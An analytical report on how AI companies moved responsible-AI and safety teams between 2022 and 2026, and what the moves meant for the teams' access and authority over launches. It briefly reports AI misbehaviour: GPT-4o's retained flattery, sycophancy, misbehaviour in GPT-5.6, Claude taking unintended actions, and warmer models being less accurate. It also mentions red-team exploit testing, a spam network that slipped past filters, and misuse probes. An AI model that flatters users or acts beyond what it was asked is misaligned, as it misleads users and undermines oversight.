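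The clearest benefit of sitting inside a product or engineering group was better information. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams there learned more about product teams' plans and could set their own priorities by risk. By contrast, one participant recalled that their old team, which had its own engineers, designers and product managers, "had no actual responsibility for any product" and had to persuade other groups to work with it. Product teams usually agreed only if someone there had a personal interest in ethics and spare time.

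People also told Ali and colleagues that their work went well when they joined a project at the design stage. More often, teams consulted them after the model had finished training, and everyone scrambled to fix problems just before launch. These accounts support Microsoft's case for moving its specialists and Chen's similar argument for OpenAI's 2026 changes.

But ethics staff rarely had the authority to act on what they learned. Product managers controlled the time and money, including any budget for replacing flawed training data. A former engineer at a large company said no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A director outside the field, at a company that academics had criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said each team had its own standards and small teams could not audit everything.

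Targets made this worse because product teams work toward a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had to show that their proposals would not hurt those numbers. One interviewee, a former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. The evidence had to be so concrete that he never saw anyone produce it. Similarly, suppose an image tool would lose 2% of its weekly users if it blocked the names of living artists. A product team could measure that loss within days, but estimating how many commissions the artists would keep might take a year, and no one on the team would have a target for it.

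Staff adapted by changing how they spoke to product teams. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found the same tactic, along with appeals to coming regulation, and use the term "minimum viable ethics" for the result, because both approaches worked only for problems that made the product worse or might break a rule. Microsoft's memo on Bing Image Creator had similarly warned about risks to the brand, but the company did not adopt its two main proposals.

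The studies also offer a reason to take Meta's smaller group of transfers seriously. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the most lasting successes as reusable tools built into infrastructure that many products share. If a bias test runs automatically for every team, no one has to persuade each team to use it. The few people Meta sent to AI infrastructure were better placed to build such a test than their colleagues on a single product.

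Reorganizations can undo much of this. Because ethics staff got results mainly through personal relationships, they had to start over with new colleagues after each one. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects people had already tried. A former member of Meta's Responsible AI team who stayed until mid-2025 would have gone through at least two reorganizations.

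Neither study can show whether specialists do more good inside product groups, because neither followed the same staff before and after a move or measured whether the products improved. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Both teams found some participants through referrals, which tends to bring in people who know one another. The studies' accounts of daily obstacles are more reliable, because people in different jobs at different companies described the same ones.

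*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) reports that 11 of its 26 interviewees did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official roles, and that a few described stress as a result. Specialists who move into a product group can end up in the same position if their new job description leaves out their responsible-AI work.

They also take on more personal risk, because their promotions depend on metrics that their objections might lower. One man who had started his company's ethics program told Ali and colleagues that he left because, if a serious problem came up close to a launch, he would have been the one to find it and tell the team to stop. He was not senior enough to make that decision and had no protection if he did.

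## Google moves responsible-AI staff closer to model building, 2024

From 2018, a separate Responsible Innovation team at Google reviewed other teams' AI projects and was responsible for raising objections. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research developed methods for testing and improving models. In 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. It moved the reviewers to Trust and Safety, which handles abuse of Google's products and is in the same division as the company's lobbyists.

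### How a Responsible Innovation review worked

Jen Gennai, who had led user research in Trust and Safety, helped write Google's AI Principles in 2017 and set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. The Principles listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, her team drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice.

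The team ran the reviews day to day and made the first assessment of each project, the technology news site WinBuzzer reported when Google had completed about 100 reviews. Most projects had complied with the Principles, though some reviews led Google to change its research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from video of their lips.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, including reviews of every generative-AI project. Reviewers compared early product designs with existing and proposed law, industry standards and the Principles. The product team could then address any problems, for example by adding safety filters or training the model further.

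One review concerned a tool that makes realistic pictures of people. People can use it to create deepfakes and spread misinformation, but a small business can also use it to illustrate its advertising without hiring a photographer. Google decided to offer the technology with strict testing and filters, which required a judgment that the benefit to small businesses outweighed the harm from deepfakes that would get past the filters.

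Google had already moved the reviewers' team once, into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, to centralize governance, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google also had separate review processes for health, cloud computing and consumer hardware, and in 2023 it was merging AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks.

### The reviewers go to Trust and Safety

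Gennai left suddenly in early 2024, and Google transferred 90% of her team to Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that the company could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. The team lost its founder at about the time its managers changed, as did Joanne Jang's and Andrea Vallone's teams at OpenAI.

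Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned the transfer in a memo to staff that April, *Building for our AI future*. He wrote that the company had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing, and that it was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

This arrangement was better for reviewers than Microsoft's or Meta's transfers into product groups, because Trust and Safety does not build Gemini and its managers do not need any particular model to ship. Most of the team also moved together. The risk was that the type of review would change. Google's content policy for generative AI bans specific things, such as hate speech and instructions for making dangerous goods. A department used to enforcing rules can test for those very well, but it has no rule to apply to questions like the one about realistic pictures.

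Google still has experts check each launch against its responsibility standards, according to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). That alone doesn't show whether the experts still argue about who gains and who loses from a product or mostly confirm that its filters work.

### The researchers go to DeepMind

When Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023, it left its responsible-AI staff in Google Research, under James Manyika. For the next year, the people who studied bias and harm in models worked in a different organization from most of the people who built them.

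Pichai ended this arrangement in his April 2024 memo, moving the Responsible AI teams in Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He did not say how many people would move. He also moved Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind, and Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* treated that consolidation as the main news. The consolidation also made the smaller transfer hard to avoid, since any Responsible AI staff left in Research would have been studying large models in an organization that no longer built them.

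Access mattered because the researchers had to know when the trainers were about to train a reward model. In 2023 Google's researchers released DICES, a dataset that records how people of different backgrounds judge the safety of a chatbot's answers. Suppose ten raters assess a joke about a religious minority. Seven find it harmless, but the three who belong to that minority find it offensive. If a company keeps only the majority view, it labels the joke safe, and a reward model trained on that label learns to give such jokes high scores. If the data also record who gave each rating, the trainers can see that the objections came from one group and decide how much weight to give them. They have to decide this before they train the reward model.

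With another method, agile classifiers, researchers can build a filter for a new kind of abusive language from as few as 80 examples and adapt it within a day. Older approaches could need millions of examples and months of work. If users found a new way to get slurs out of Gemini, a researcher who was told that day could have a filter ready the next.

Google moved its researchers closer to the model builders and its reviewers elsewhere, which suits both jobs, though Pichai did not present it as a principle. Researchers benefit from working beside trainers because a new test or dataset is of little use until trainers adopt it. Reviewers need some distance, since a review is useful only if it can go against the people who own the project. OpenAI's policy writers and evaluators, whom it moved together in 2026, differ in the same way.

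The jobs are less distinct in practice. A researcher who designs a safety test also influences which models pass it, and after April 2024 the Google researchers who designed such tests worked for the lab that built the models being tested.

### DeepMind's safety and alignment organization

DeepMind already had safety researchers of its own. In February 2024 it announced a new organization, AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer science professor who had worked on safety at the driverless-car company Waymo. According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024), the organization put a new AGI safety team alongside Scalable Alignment, an existing team in London.

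By August, Dragan's organization had three parts, according to the AGI team's post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. The AGI Safety & Alignment team studied catastrophic risks from future systems and tested current models for dangerous abilities. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the models Google was selling. Voices of All in Alignment worked on models that serve people with different values and viewpoints. Staff working on Gemini's everyday safety therefore had the same boss as those studying longer-term risk.

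The AGI team had nearly doubled in under two years, growing by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. A team member put its size at between 30 and 50, depending on where one draws the boundary, and said there was no sharp line between its work and Gemini Safety's. Several AGI projects and most Gemini Safety projects aimed at safety practices that staff could test immediately. But the team member guessed that the AGI team's research would progress about ten times more slowly if it worked only on such practices.

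The AGI team has since moved much closer to the product. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that the team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now expect the first AI systems that greatly speed up AI research to resemble today's models, so a fix for Gemini has a good chance of working on those systems too. One group, Deep Alignment, develops such fixes and works with Gemini teams to put them into production. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, also helped Google deploy probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

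In 2024 the AGI team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Many teams across Google now share that work. The AGI team still exists and has a leader, so the change looks more like growth than the scattering at OpenAI.

### A head of safety who also trains Gemini

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI team, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that he reports to Dragan, who at first ran only safety and now also jointly leads post-training for Gemini. The AGI team therefore came to report to a capability leader without moving, whereas OpenAI moved a behavior team under its head of post-training.

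Shah said his team's role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she recommends to the next level up that it not launch. Pichai can overrule them all. Shah did not mention a way to escalate a concern that Dragan rejects.

He objected to the question of whether his team has a veto because it treats safety staff and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. His main argument is that Gemini is hard to build. Google has to produce a single model that follows instructions, runs fast, handles many languages, behaves safely and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements, and a change meant to improve one of them can unpredictably damage others. So the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and people get one adopted by showing exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything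 else.

If he is right, Dragan's second job is a considerable advantage. She can find out from her own staff whether a new reward signal will make Gemini worse at Hindi, while a safety lead outside post-training would have to ask someone else. Her support also counts for more with the executives above her. But she shares responsibility for the model that a warning would delay. She probably understands the risks better than most post-training leaders would, since she came from safety, but the structure doesn't guarantee that her successor will.

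Her group also controls post-training, the stage where surprises are most likely. Shah argued that a model's abilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google can rely on recent tests of an earlier model if it sets its alarm well below the point of danger. To use invented numbers, if danger begins at 80 on some scale, the alarm is at 60, and models gain about 5 points a month, a score of 50 last month means about 55 today, which is still safe. But a small change in post-training can suddenly alter a model's willingness to do harm. DeepMind therefore tests this willingness before every launch, for instance by checking whether the model will help write a suicide note, and Shah said that bad enough results stop the launch.

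A DeepMind job advertisement also suggests that at least part of Gemini's day-to-day safety work now happens within post-training. In June, DeepMind (2026) advertised for a senior scientist in "Gemini Safety Post-Training" and preferred candidates with experience of reward modeling and of safety systems that run outside the model.

In August 2026, Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over the lab and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Shah had cited Hassabis's founding mission as one reason DeepMind funded safety research it did not strictly need. Kavukcuoglu may value it just as much, but he took over when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and the lab was under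 pressure to ship.

### Ninety people leave DeepMind, 2026

Later that month Google planned a partial reversal of the 2024 pattern, moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research two years earlier.

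The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message-board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's report, describes a team that tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members feared that the move would make their research less independent and cut them off from Gemini's developers, so that they would no longer know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

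Google said it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" so they could better inform the safety of its models. This explanation is plausible for the reviewers, since the former Responsible Innovation staff had gone to the same division. But Pichai had moved researchers to DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, and that reason was still as strong.

The staff's worry about independence is understandable because global affairs has interests of its own, even though critics of OpenAI's 2026 changes wanted safety staff further from the people who train models. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini made some users' delusions worse, lawmakers could use the study to justify rules that the division's lobbyists were opposing. A weapons tester might manage after the move if DeepMind keeps handing over its models early enough. But a psychologist who wants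 to study a new memory feature before its release has to hear about it while DeepMind is still building it.

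## Anthropic gathers societal-impact research in a separate institute, 2026

Anthropic moved part of this work in the opposite direction. In March 2026 it put its Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use its model Claude and how that use affects them, into a new research unit called the Anthropic Institute, whose main job is to tell the public what the company is learning. The staff who shape Claude's character, however, work on the Alignment team, which helps train the model.

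### The Societal Impacts team before 2026

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recruited Deep Ganguli from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where Ganguli was research director. Ganguli started the Societal Impacts team alone, when Anthropic was only a research lab. By December 2025 the team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, according to Field (2025), *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*.

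Before Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, the team tested models and tried to guess how people would use them. Once thousands and later millions of people were using Claude, the team could not tell what they were using it for. Reading their conversations would have shown this but compromised their privacy. After consulting engineers and civil society groups, the team built Clio, a tool that sorts conversations by topic and shows researchers the clusters, which range from building mobile apps to interpreting dreams.

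Miles McCain, who built Clio, and his colleague Alex Tamkin used it with the company's safeguards team to look for misuse. They found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam designed to rank well in search engines, which Anthropic's safety filters had missed. A filter that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag a request for a web page about cheap flights, but a few thousand similar requests look suspicious once a tool groups them. Anthropic stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio part of its safety monitoring. The researchers also publicly described the weakness so that other companies could check their own systems for it.

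The team's work also changed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. In a project begun in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans discussed and set rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their rules with its own and made some changes. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so it was large enough to show where the public clearly disagreed with the company. It was too small to show much about minorities, since a religious group that makes up 2% of the population would have had about 20 members in it.

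Field describes a few such changes over about four years, without giving a total. Most team members wanted the company to use their research more, both to improve its models and in products such as Claude Code. Ganguli met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they often discussed how to do that. Ganguli did not talk regularly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do so. Because the team was free to choose its own projects, executives evidently did not always know about them.

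Clio is also limited to analyzing conversations, so it doesn't show what people do afterward. If a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband, researchers can study the advice, but they don't learn whether she left or was glad she did. McCain said this made some of the most important problems hard to study.

### Three teams under a co-founder

The institute opened on March 11, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined Societal Impacts with Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs, and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do. The red team had Claude search Firefox's code for security holes, and later tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them.

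Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute started with about 30 people and that Clark, who leads it, expected the number to double every year. At that rate it would have about 120 staff by March 2028. If Societal Impacts still had nine members at the launch, it made up less than a third of the institute.

Clark moved from head of public policy to head of public benefit. Anthropic did not name his manager when it announced the change. As a co-founder, he can talk to Amodei regardless of whom he reports to, and he told Field that he and Amodei had discussed transparency the week before. The reorganization probably gave Societal Impacts a better-connected advocate.

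Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over Public Policy, the department that promotes Anthropic's positions on subjects such as export controls. This separated Anthropic's researchers from its advocates, whereas Google planned to put about 90 of its responsibility staff in the same division as its lobbyists. The separation is incomplete because the institute's leader had been Anthropic's main policy voice for more than five years and presumably still cares how the institute's research affects Washington.

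In a research agenda published that May, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed and more frequent data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work, as an early warning of disruption to jobs. It also promised research on where society most needs protection against new security threats, and more information on how AI tools have sped up the company's own work. Because that information would also interest competitors, publishing it will be a good test of how open the institute can be.

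The agenda also lists questions that a product team would have little reason to ask. One is whether AI companies, working with governments, could adjust how fast AI spreads through a particular industry, much as central banks raise interest rates to cool an economy. Slowing that spread would reduce Anthropic's sales. Another is how to run a fire drill for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, so that AI company leaders, boards and governments can practice their decisions.

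### Influence without a veto

Anthropic says the institute will shape the company's decisions, for example by getting it to release data it would otherwise keep private or change its approach to releases. Anthropic cites Project Glasswing, which uses the institute's analyses of cyber threats, as an example of a changed approach to releases. The agenda does not give the institute any power to stop a training run or block a release.

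If the institute's researchers found that Claude's memory of past conversations made some isolated users more dependent on Claude, they could publish the finding or try to persuade the product team to change the feature. They could also take the finding to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and the trustees own no shares in the company. The trust helped the institute write its agenda, and Anthropic expects the institute's work to become an increasingly important input to the trust.

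This route avoids the managers who want the feature to ship, which is more than OpenAI has publicly offered its behavior staff. But people who choose directors are better placed to change a company's direction than to hold back one feature, and they might well learn about the problem only after millions of people had started using the feature.

### Character work belongs to Alignment

According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team studies the risks of AI models and how to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless, and it develops and implements "the ideal persona" for Claude. For both jobs, its researchers build the datasets and training environments from which the model learns. At OpenAI, the comparable researchers belong to post-training, and the company's job advertisement for them refers to "capability problems". Much the same work is therefore called safety work at Anthropic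 but not at OpenAI.

Anthropic's hiring suggests that the name is accurate, since two of its hires came from jobs where success was not measured mainly by how many people used a product. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive the people overseeing them. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", though his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), does not name a team. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's refusal-policy team, joined Anthropic's Alignment team.

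Character researchers who work on training can change Claude directly, as Mark Chen wanted for OpenAI's behavior team. But the Alignment team also tests whether models stay honest and harmless in many circumstances, so it checks some of its own work. Researchers who write both the training examples and the tests tend to cover the same situations in both, and can leave the same situations out of both.

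A second group at Anthropic, the "Models Research Pod", can catch some of what others miss. *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), a job advertisement Anthropic posted five days before it announced the institute, offered recruits to the pod a salary of $350,000 to $850,000. They would test Claude against its constitution, including the quality of its advice when the stakes are high, and use the results to improve the model with the fine-tuning team, which trains it further after pretraining.

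Anthropic was therefore strengthening the link between Societal Impacts and training in the same week that it moved the team into a unit with a public mission. One of the institute's first hires was Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic hired her to connect its economic research to model training.

### Does trained character hold up?

Anthropic's arrangement depends on its training still working when a user does something the trainers did not foresee. According to Anthropic, its Alignment team published examples in October 2026 of unintended actions by Claude, both in tests and in the company's own use of the model. The examples give some reason to doubt the training because they show that it sometimes fails, but they do not show how often it fails or whether a different character would have prevented the failures.

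Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models were less accurate. This result is more informative because their experiment had a comparison, although it did not involve Anthropic's character team. It suggests that character training can affect a model's behavior well beyond the conversations used for it, though perhaps not in the ways trainers wanted. A team that trained Claude to be kind would also need to check its accuracy on arithmetic and drug doses.

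The institute's agenda lists as an open question how to measure a constitution's influence on a model once people are using it, and Anthropic says it will extend its earlier research on this. A direct test would compare two versions of Claude, one trained with the constitution and one without it but otherwise identical, on several hundred real requests about subjects absent from the training data. If the first gave candid answers to 85% of the requests and the second to 80%, the constitution would account for five percentage points, within sampling error, and the rest of the training for most of the candor. Only Anthropic can run this test on its own models, because outsiders don't have access to the second version.

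### What separation buys and costs

Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicize, and to share them with the public and executives. He said he had never felt unsupported by leadership in his four years at Anthropic. Two of his recruits had been choosing between his team and graduate school at MIT, and worried that academics might be freer to publish unflattering results. He answered that the team had so far been able to publish such results.

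Field was more skeptical. The team's work needs Anthropic's approval, and public relations staff stayed with her throughout her visit and would not let her see the researchers' desks. She also doubted that the team's freedom would last in a company with so much money at stake. An institute led by a co-founder is harder to silence quietly than a team of nine was, because journalists would notice if it stopped publishing, but it still belongs to the company it studies.

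When Field asked Clark what would happen if the research made Anthropic look bad, he pointed to the founders' shared belief in disclosure. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which may legally pursue aims other than profit. Clark also gave a commercial reason for funding the research, telling Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic treated its investment in safety as a profit center. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) similarly justifies keeping safety research inside the company on the grounds that it has both public and for-profit value.

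The commercial argument works for the spam study, since customers like a company that finds and fixes its own weaknesses. It works less well for a finding that a popular feature harms some of its heaviest users, because sales would suffer first and any gain in trust would take years. When the institute launched, a dispute with the Pentagon was already threatening hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and the company was reportedly planning to list its shares that year. The motive for research into harms like these would have to come mostly from the founders' values.

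Anthropic has not set aside a share of its computing power for the institute. Outside the training of its largest models, the company divides computing power week by week according to what seems most important. Clark did not expect conflicts, but when a product team and a social scientist want the same chips in the week before a launch, the product team will usually have the more urgent case. A guaranteed minimum, even a small one, would give the institute better protection.

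A separate institute puts its researchers further from the model, a drawback Anthropic has tried to limit by keeping the institute inside the company. Anthropic argues that research on AI's effects on society, like safety research, needs close contact with the newest systems. Much of that contact is informal. Before the institute existed, McCain and his colleagues sat a couple of rows from the trust and safety staff and sent them concerns over Slack. Field also reports that Tamkin, who had worked on the spam study, had moved to Alignment, where he could work on making the models safer for users. If other researchers who want to change Claude also move, the institute could be left mainly with people who prefer to write about it.

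Working inside the company also affects which questions researchers ask. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations and analyzed the results. Anthropic collected the data and shared only aggregate figures, so the groups had to trust that the company's tool had sorted the conversations correctly.

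## What the moves changed and what they left alone

Most moves since 2022 brought people closer to model training, but Anthropic's institute and Google's plan for its 90 responsibility staff took them further away. The table compares eleven of the moves at five companies. The launch-authority column covers each team's own power, not that of the executives above it.

| Team and date | Work | People moved | New boss or home | Unit | Leader | Stated reason | Launch authority, before → after |
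|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, Oct 2022 | Helping designers apply AI rules | Unknown; about 7 stayed and lost their jobs in Mar 2023 | Mostly product teams | Scattered, then abolished | Unknown | Specialist advice inside design teams | Advice only → unknown |
| Meta Responsible AI, Nov 2023 | Finding problems in how Meta built AI | Unknown | Generative-AI group and AI infrastructure | Split | Unknown | More resources for generative AI | Unknown → unknown |
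| Google Responsible Innovation, early 2024 | Reviewing AI projects | 90% of the team | Trust and Safety | Mostly kept | Left | More investment in AI testing | Reviewed projects, veto unknown → unknown |
| Google Responsible AI, Apr 2024 | Testing and improving models | Unknown | Google DeepMind | Moved as teams | Unknown | Closeness to model building | Unknown → unknown |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, Oct 2024 | Policy research | Unknown | Ronnie Chatterji for the economists, various for others | Scattered, except the economists | Left | Unknown | Advice only → unknown |
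| OpenAI Model Behavior, Aug 2025 | Personality and tone | About 14 | Max Schwarzer, Post-Training | Kept | New post, then left | Closeness to model development | Advice only → unknown |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, Feb 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | 7 | Unknown | Scattered | New post, then left | "Routine reorganisation" | Unknown → unknown |
| OpenAI safety teams, Mar and Jul 2026 | Refusal policy, safety tests, safeguards | Unknown | Mark Chen, then Mia Glaese under him | Kept | Left | Faster releases, earlier say in decisions | Advice to executives → the same on paper |
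| Anthropic Societal Impacts, Mar 2026 | Effects of Claude on users | About 9 | Jack Clark | Kept, inside a larger institute | Unknown | Telling the public what Anthropic learns | Unknown → none stated |
| OpenAI Preparedness, Jul 2026 | Tests for catastrophic risk | Unknown | Saachi Jain | Disputed | New post | Streamlining, closer integration | Evidence for an advisory group → the same on paper |
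| Google AI responsibility, planned for Sept 2026 | Weapons tests, psychology of chatbot use | About 90 | Global affairs | Kept | Unknown | Bringing responsibility teams together | Unknown → unknown |

### Jobs, leaders and reasons

Most people in these teams kept a job, not counting those who resigned because the new work did not suit them, as Rosie Campbell did at OpenAI. Only Microsoft is known to have finished a move with layoffs, which affected seven people, although Meta had laid off some of its team earlier in 2023.

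Leaders were much less likely to stay. In all six cases where the leader's next step is known, the leader left the company or took another post there. Two of the three who took another post, Joanne Jang and Joshua Achiam, had also left the company by the end of July 2026. The six cases probably exaggerate the pattern, because reporters are more likely to cover a reorganization when a prominent person leaves. They also don't show that the moves caused leaders to leave. OpenAI split up AGI Readiness as Miles Brundage resigned, so his departure may have caused the move.

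The most common reason companies gave was closeness to the people who build the model or product, which Microsoft, Google and OpenAI cited in five of the eleven cases. But this reason can support opposite moves, since Google cited it both when it moved researchers into DeepMind and when it planned to move staff out.

Executives mentioned speed mostly to their own staff, as in John Montgomery's meeting at Microsoft and Chen's July memo at OpenAI. Money also played a part. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares when it reorganized Preparedness, and The Next Web reports that Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. It is unclear whether he would count any safety work as one.

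### Launch authority on paper

The last column has the most gaps, and the companies' published policies fill few of them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, quotes the release rules of 12 developers. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. At Meta, a leadership team approves a model or asks for more tests or protections. Anthropic's policy refers to decisions by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, executives accept or reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. None of these four rules gives a team in the table the power to block a release.

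*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could score badly despite having a strong informal veto, or score well while ignoring its own rules.

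OpenAI's board has a clearer power, since OpenAI (2025) says the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they also required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.

The 2026 reorganizations did not change these powers, but warnings now take a longer route to the directors. Outside directors work part time and learn most of what they know from executives.

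### The case for integration

People who favor moving safety staff next to the trainers argue that a veto at the end comes too late to be much use. Suppose an update combines nine changes that improve the model and one that makes it worse for people in distress. Blocking the update at the end means giving up the nine improvements, which is hard to argue for. Objecting when an engineer proposes the harmful change means giving up only that change. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it kept some flattery in GPT-4o to avoid losing gains in mathematics and coding.

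Access is another advantage. Safety staff need to know what the trainers are planning, and they need the unfinished model and enough computing power to test it. Someone outside the group may not realize what is missing. Critics of oversight in other industries often say that overseers see only what the people they oversee choose to show them. A researcher who attends the trainers' weekly meeting can hear about details, such as a reward signal, that nobody would have thought to mention to an outside team.

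These are good arguments for cooperation, but several of the best examples of it came without a change in who teams reported to. OpenAI's safety teams still reported to Altman when their staff helped develop the GPT-5 reward that multiplied helpfulness by safety. The drop in sycophancy with GPT-5 also came while Model Behavior was a separate team. At Anthropic, the Societal Impacts team's analysis tool became part of safety monitoring although the team belonged to neither training nor product.

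In those cases the two sides already worked together. Elsewhere, ethics staff have often had to persuade product teams to involve them, and a shared manager makes that depend less on goodwill. Sharing a manager probably helps more at a company the size of Microsoft, where a designer may never meet an ethics specialist, than at a lab where the two sit a few rows apart.

Trainers who know that a model can fail its final review have a reason to ask the reviewers' opinion early. Without that review, they can ignore early advice with less risk. A company that wants its safety staff to influence training may therefore need someone who can still reject a model at the final review, even if that person almost never does.

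### The case for independence

A reporting line affects people most directly through promotion. Suppose a tester objects whenever she sees a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, and each objection delays a release by a week. If she objects ten times over several years, on average nine of those objections will look like mistakes afterward. If the harm she prevents would have hurt the company as much as a year of delays, her objections were well worth the ten lost weeks. But a manager judged on release dates will remember the nine delays that turned out to be unnecessary, and the tester will learn to keep quiet about one-in-ten chances. A manager who isn't judged on release dates has less reason to hold those delays against her.

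A safety team inside research gets its computing power from an executive who also needs chips for the next model. This is a conflict of interest, but the executive at least has chips to give. Anthropic's institute is separate from training but has to compete for chips each week.

The strongest reason to keep policy teams separate is to protect their power to say no. Critics of banks' risk controls found that supposedly independent risk staff sat too close to the people making the profits and began to share their appetite for risk. The same can happen to policy staff without anyone ordering it. A policy writer who eats lunch with the training team every day will come to understand why the deadline matters, which is useful but can also make the writer less willing to object when the deadline is the problem.

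The commentary newsletter aidatumpoint argued in July 2026 that OpenAI had responded to reports of misbehavior in GPT-5.6 by reorganizing instead of slowing its releases. Weeks later OpenAI slowed its next model because of a finding about a Critical level of cyber ability, so safety concerns can still affect the schedule when the safety teams are inside research. But OpenAI had a written rule for that level of cyber ability, and it has published no comparable rule for tone or distress.

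Moving a team away from the lab does not by itself give it the power to block a release either. Google planned to move about 90 people out of the lab that builds Gemini. They would lose information, and there is no sign that Google gave them any authority over Gemini's release.

### Three lines of defense

Risk managers in finance and aviation have a standard model, the three lines of defense, for combining closeness to a product with distance from it. The first line is the builders, who make and sell the product and manage its risks as part of that job. The second is the overseers, specialists who help, monitor and challenge the builders. The third is the internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use the model.

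Builders and overseers both work for management, and only auditors are independent of it. Staff who test a finished model for dangerous abilities answer to executives, so they are overseers rather than auditors, however strict they are.

Model Behavior consisted mostly of builders, since it shaped the training itself, though its members acted as overseers when they tried out a model before launch. Its move into Post-Training put it with other builders, which is not very surprising. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, Meta's Responsible AI team and Google's Responsible AI researchers were overseers, mainly the kind who help by supplying expertise. Their companies moved most of them into groups of builders. If those people now do product work full time, each company has gained better-informed builders but lost overseers.

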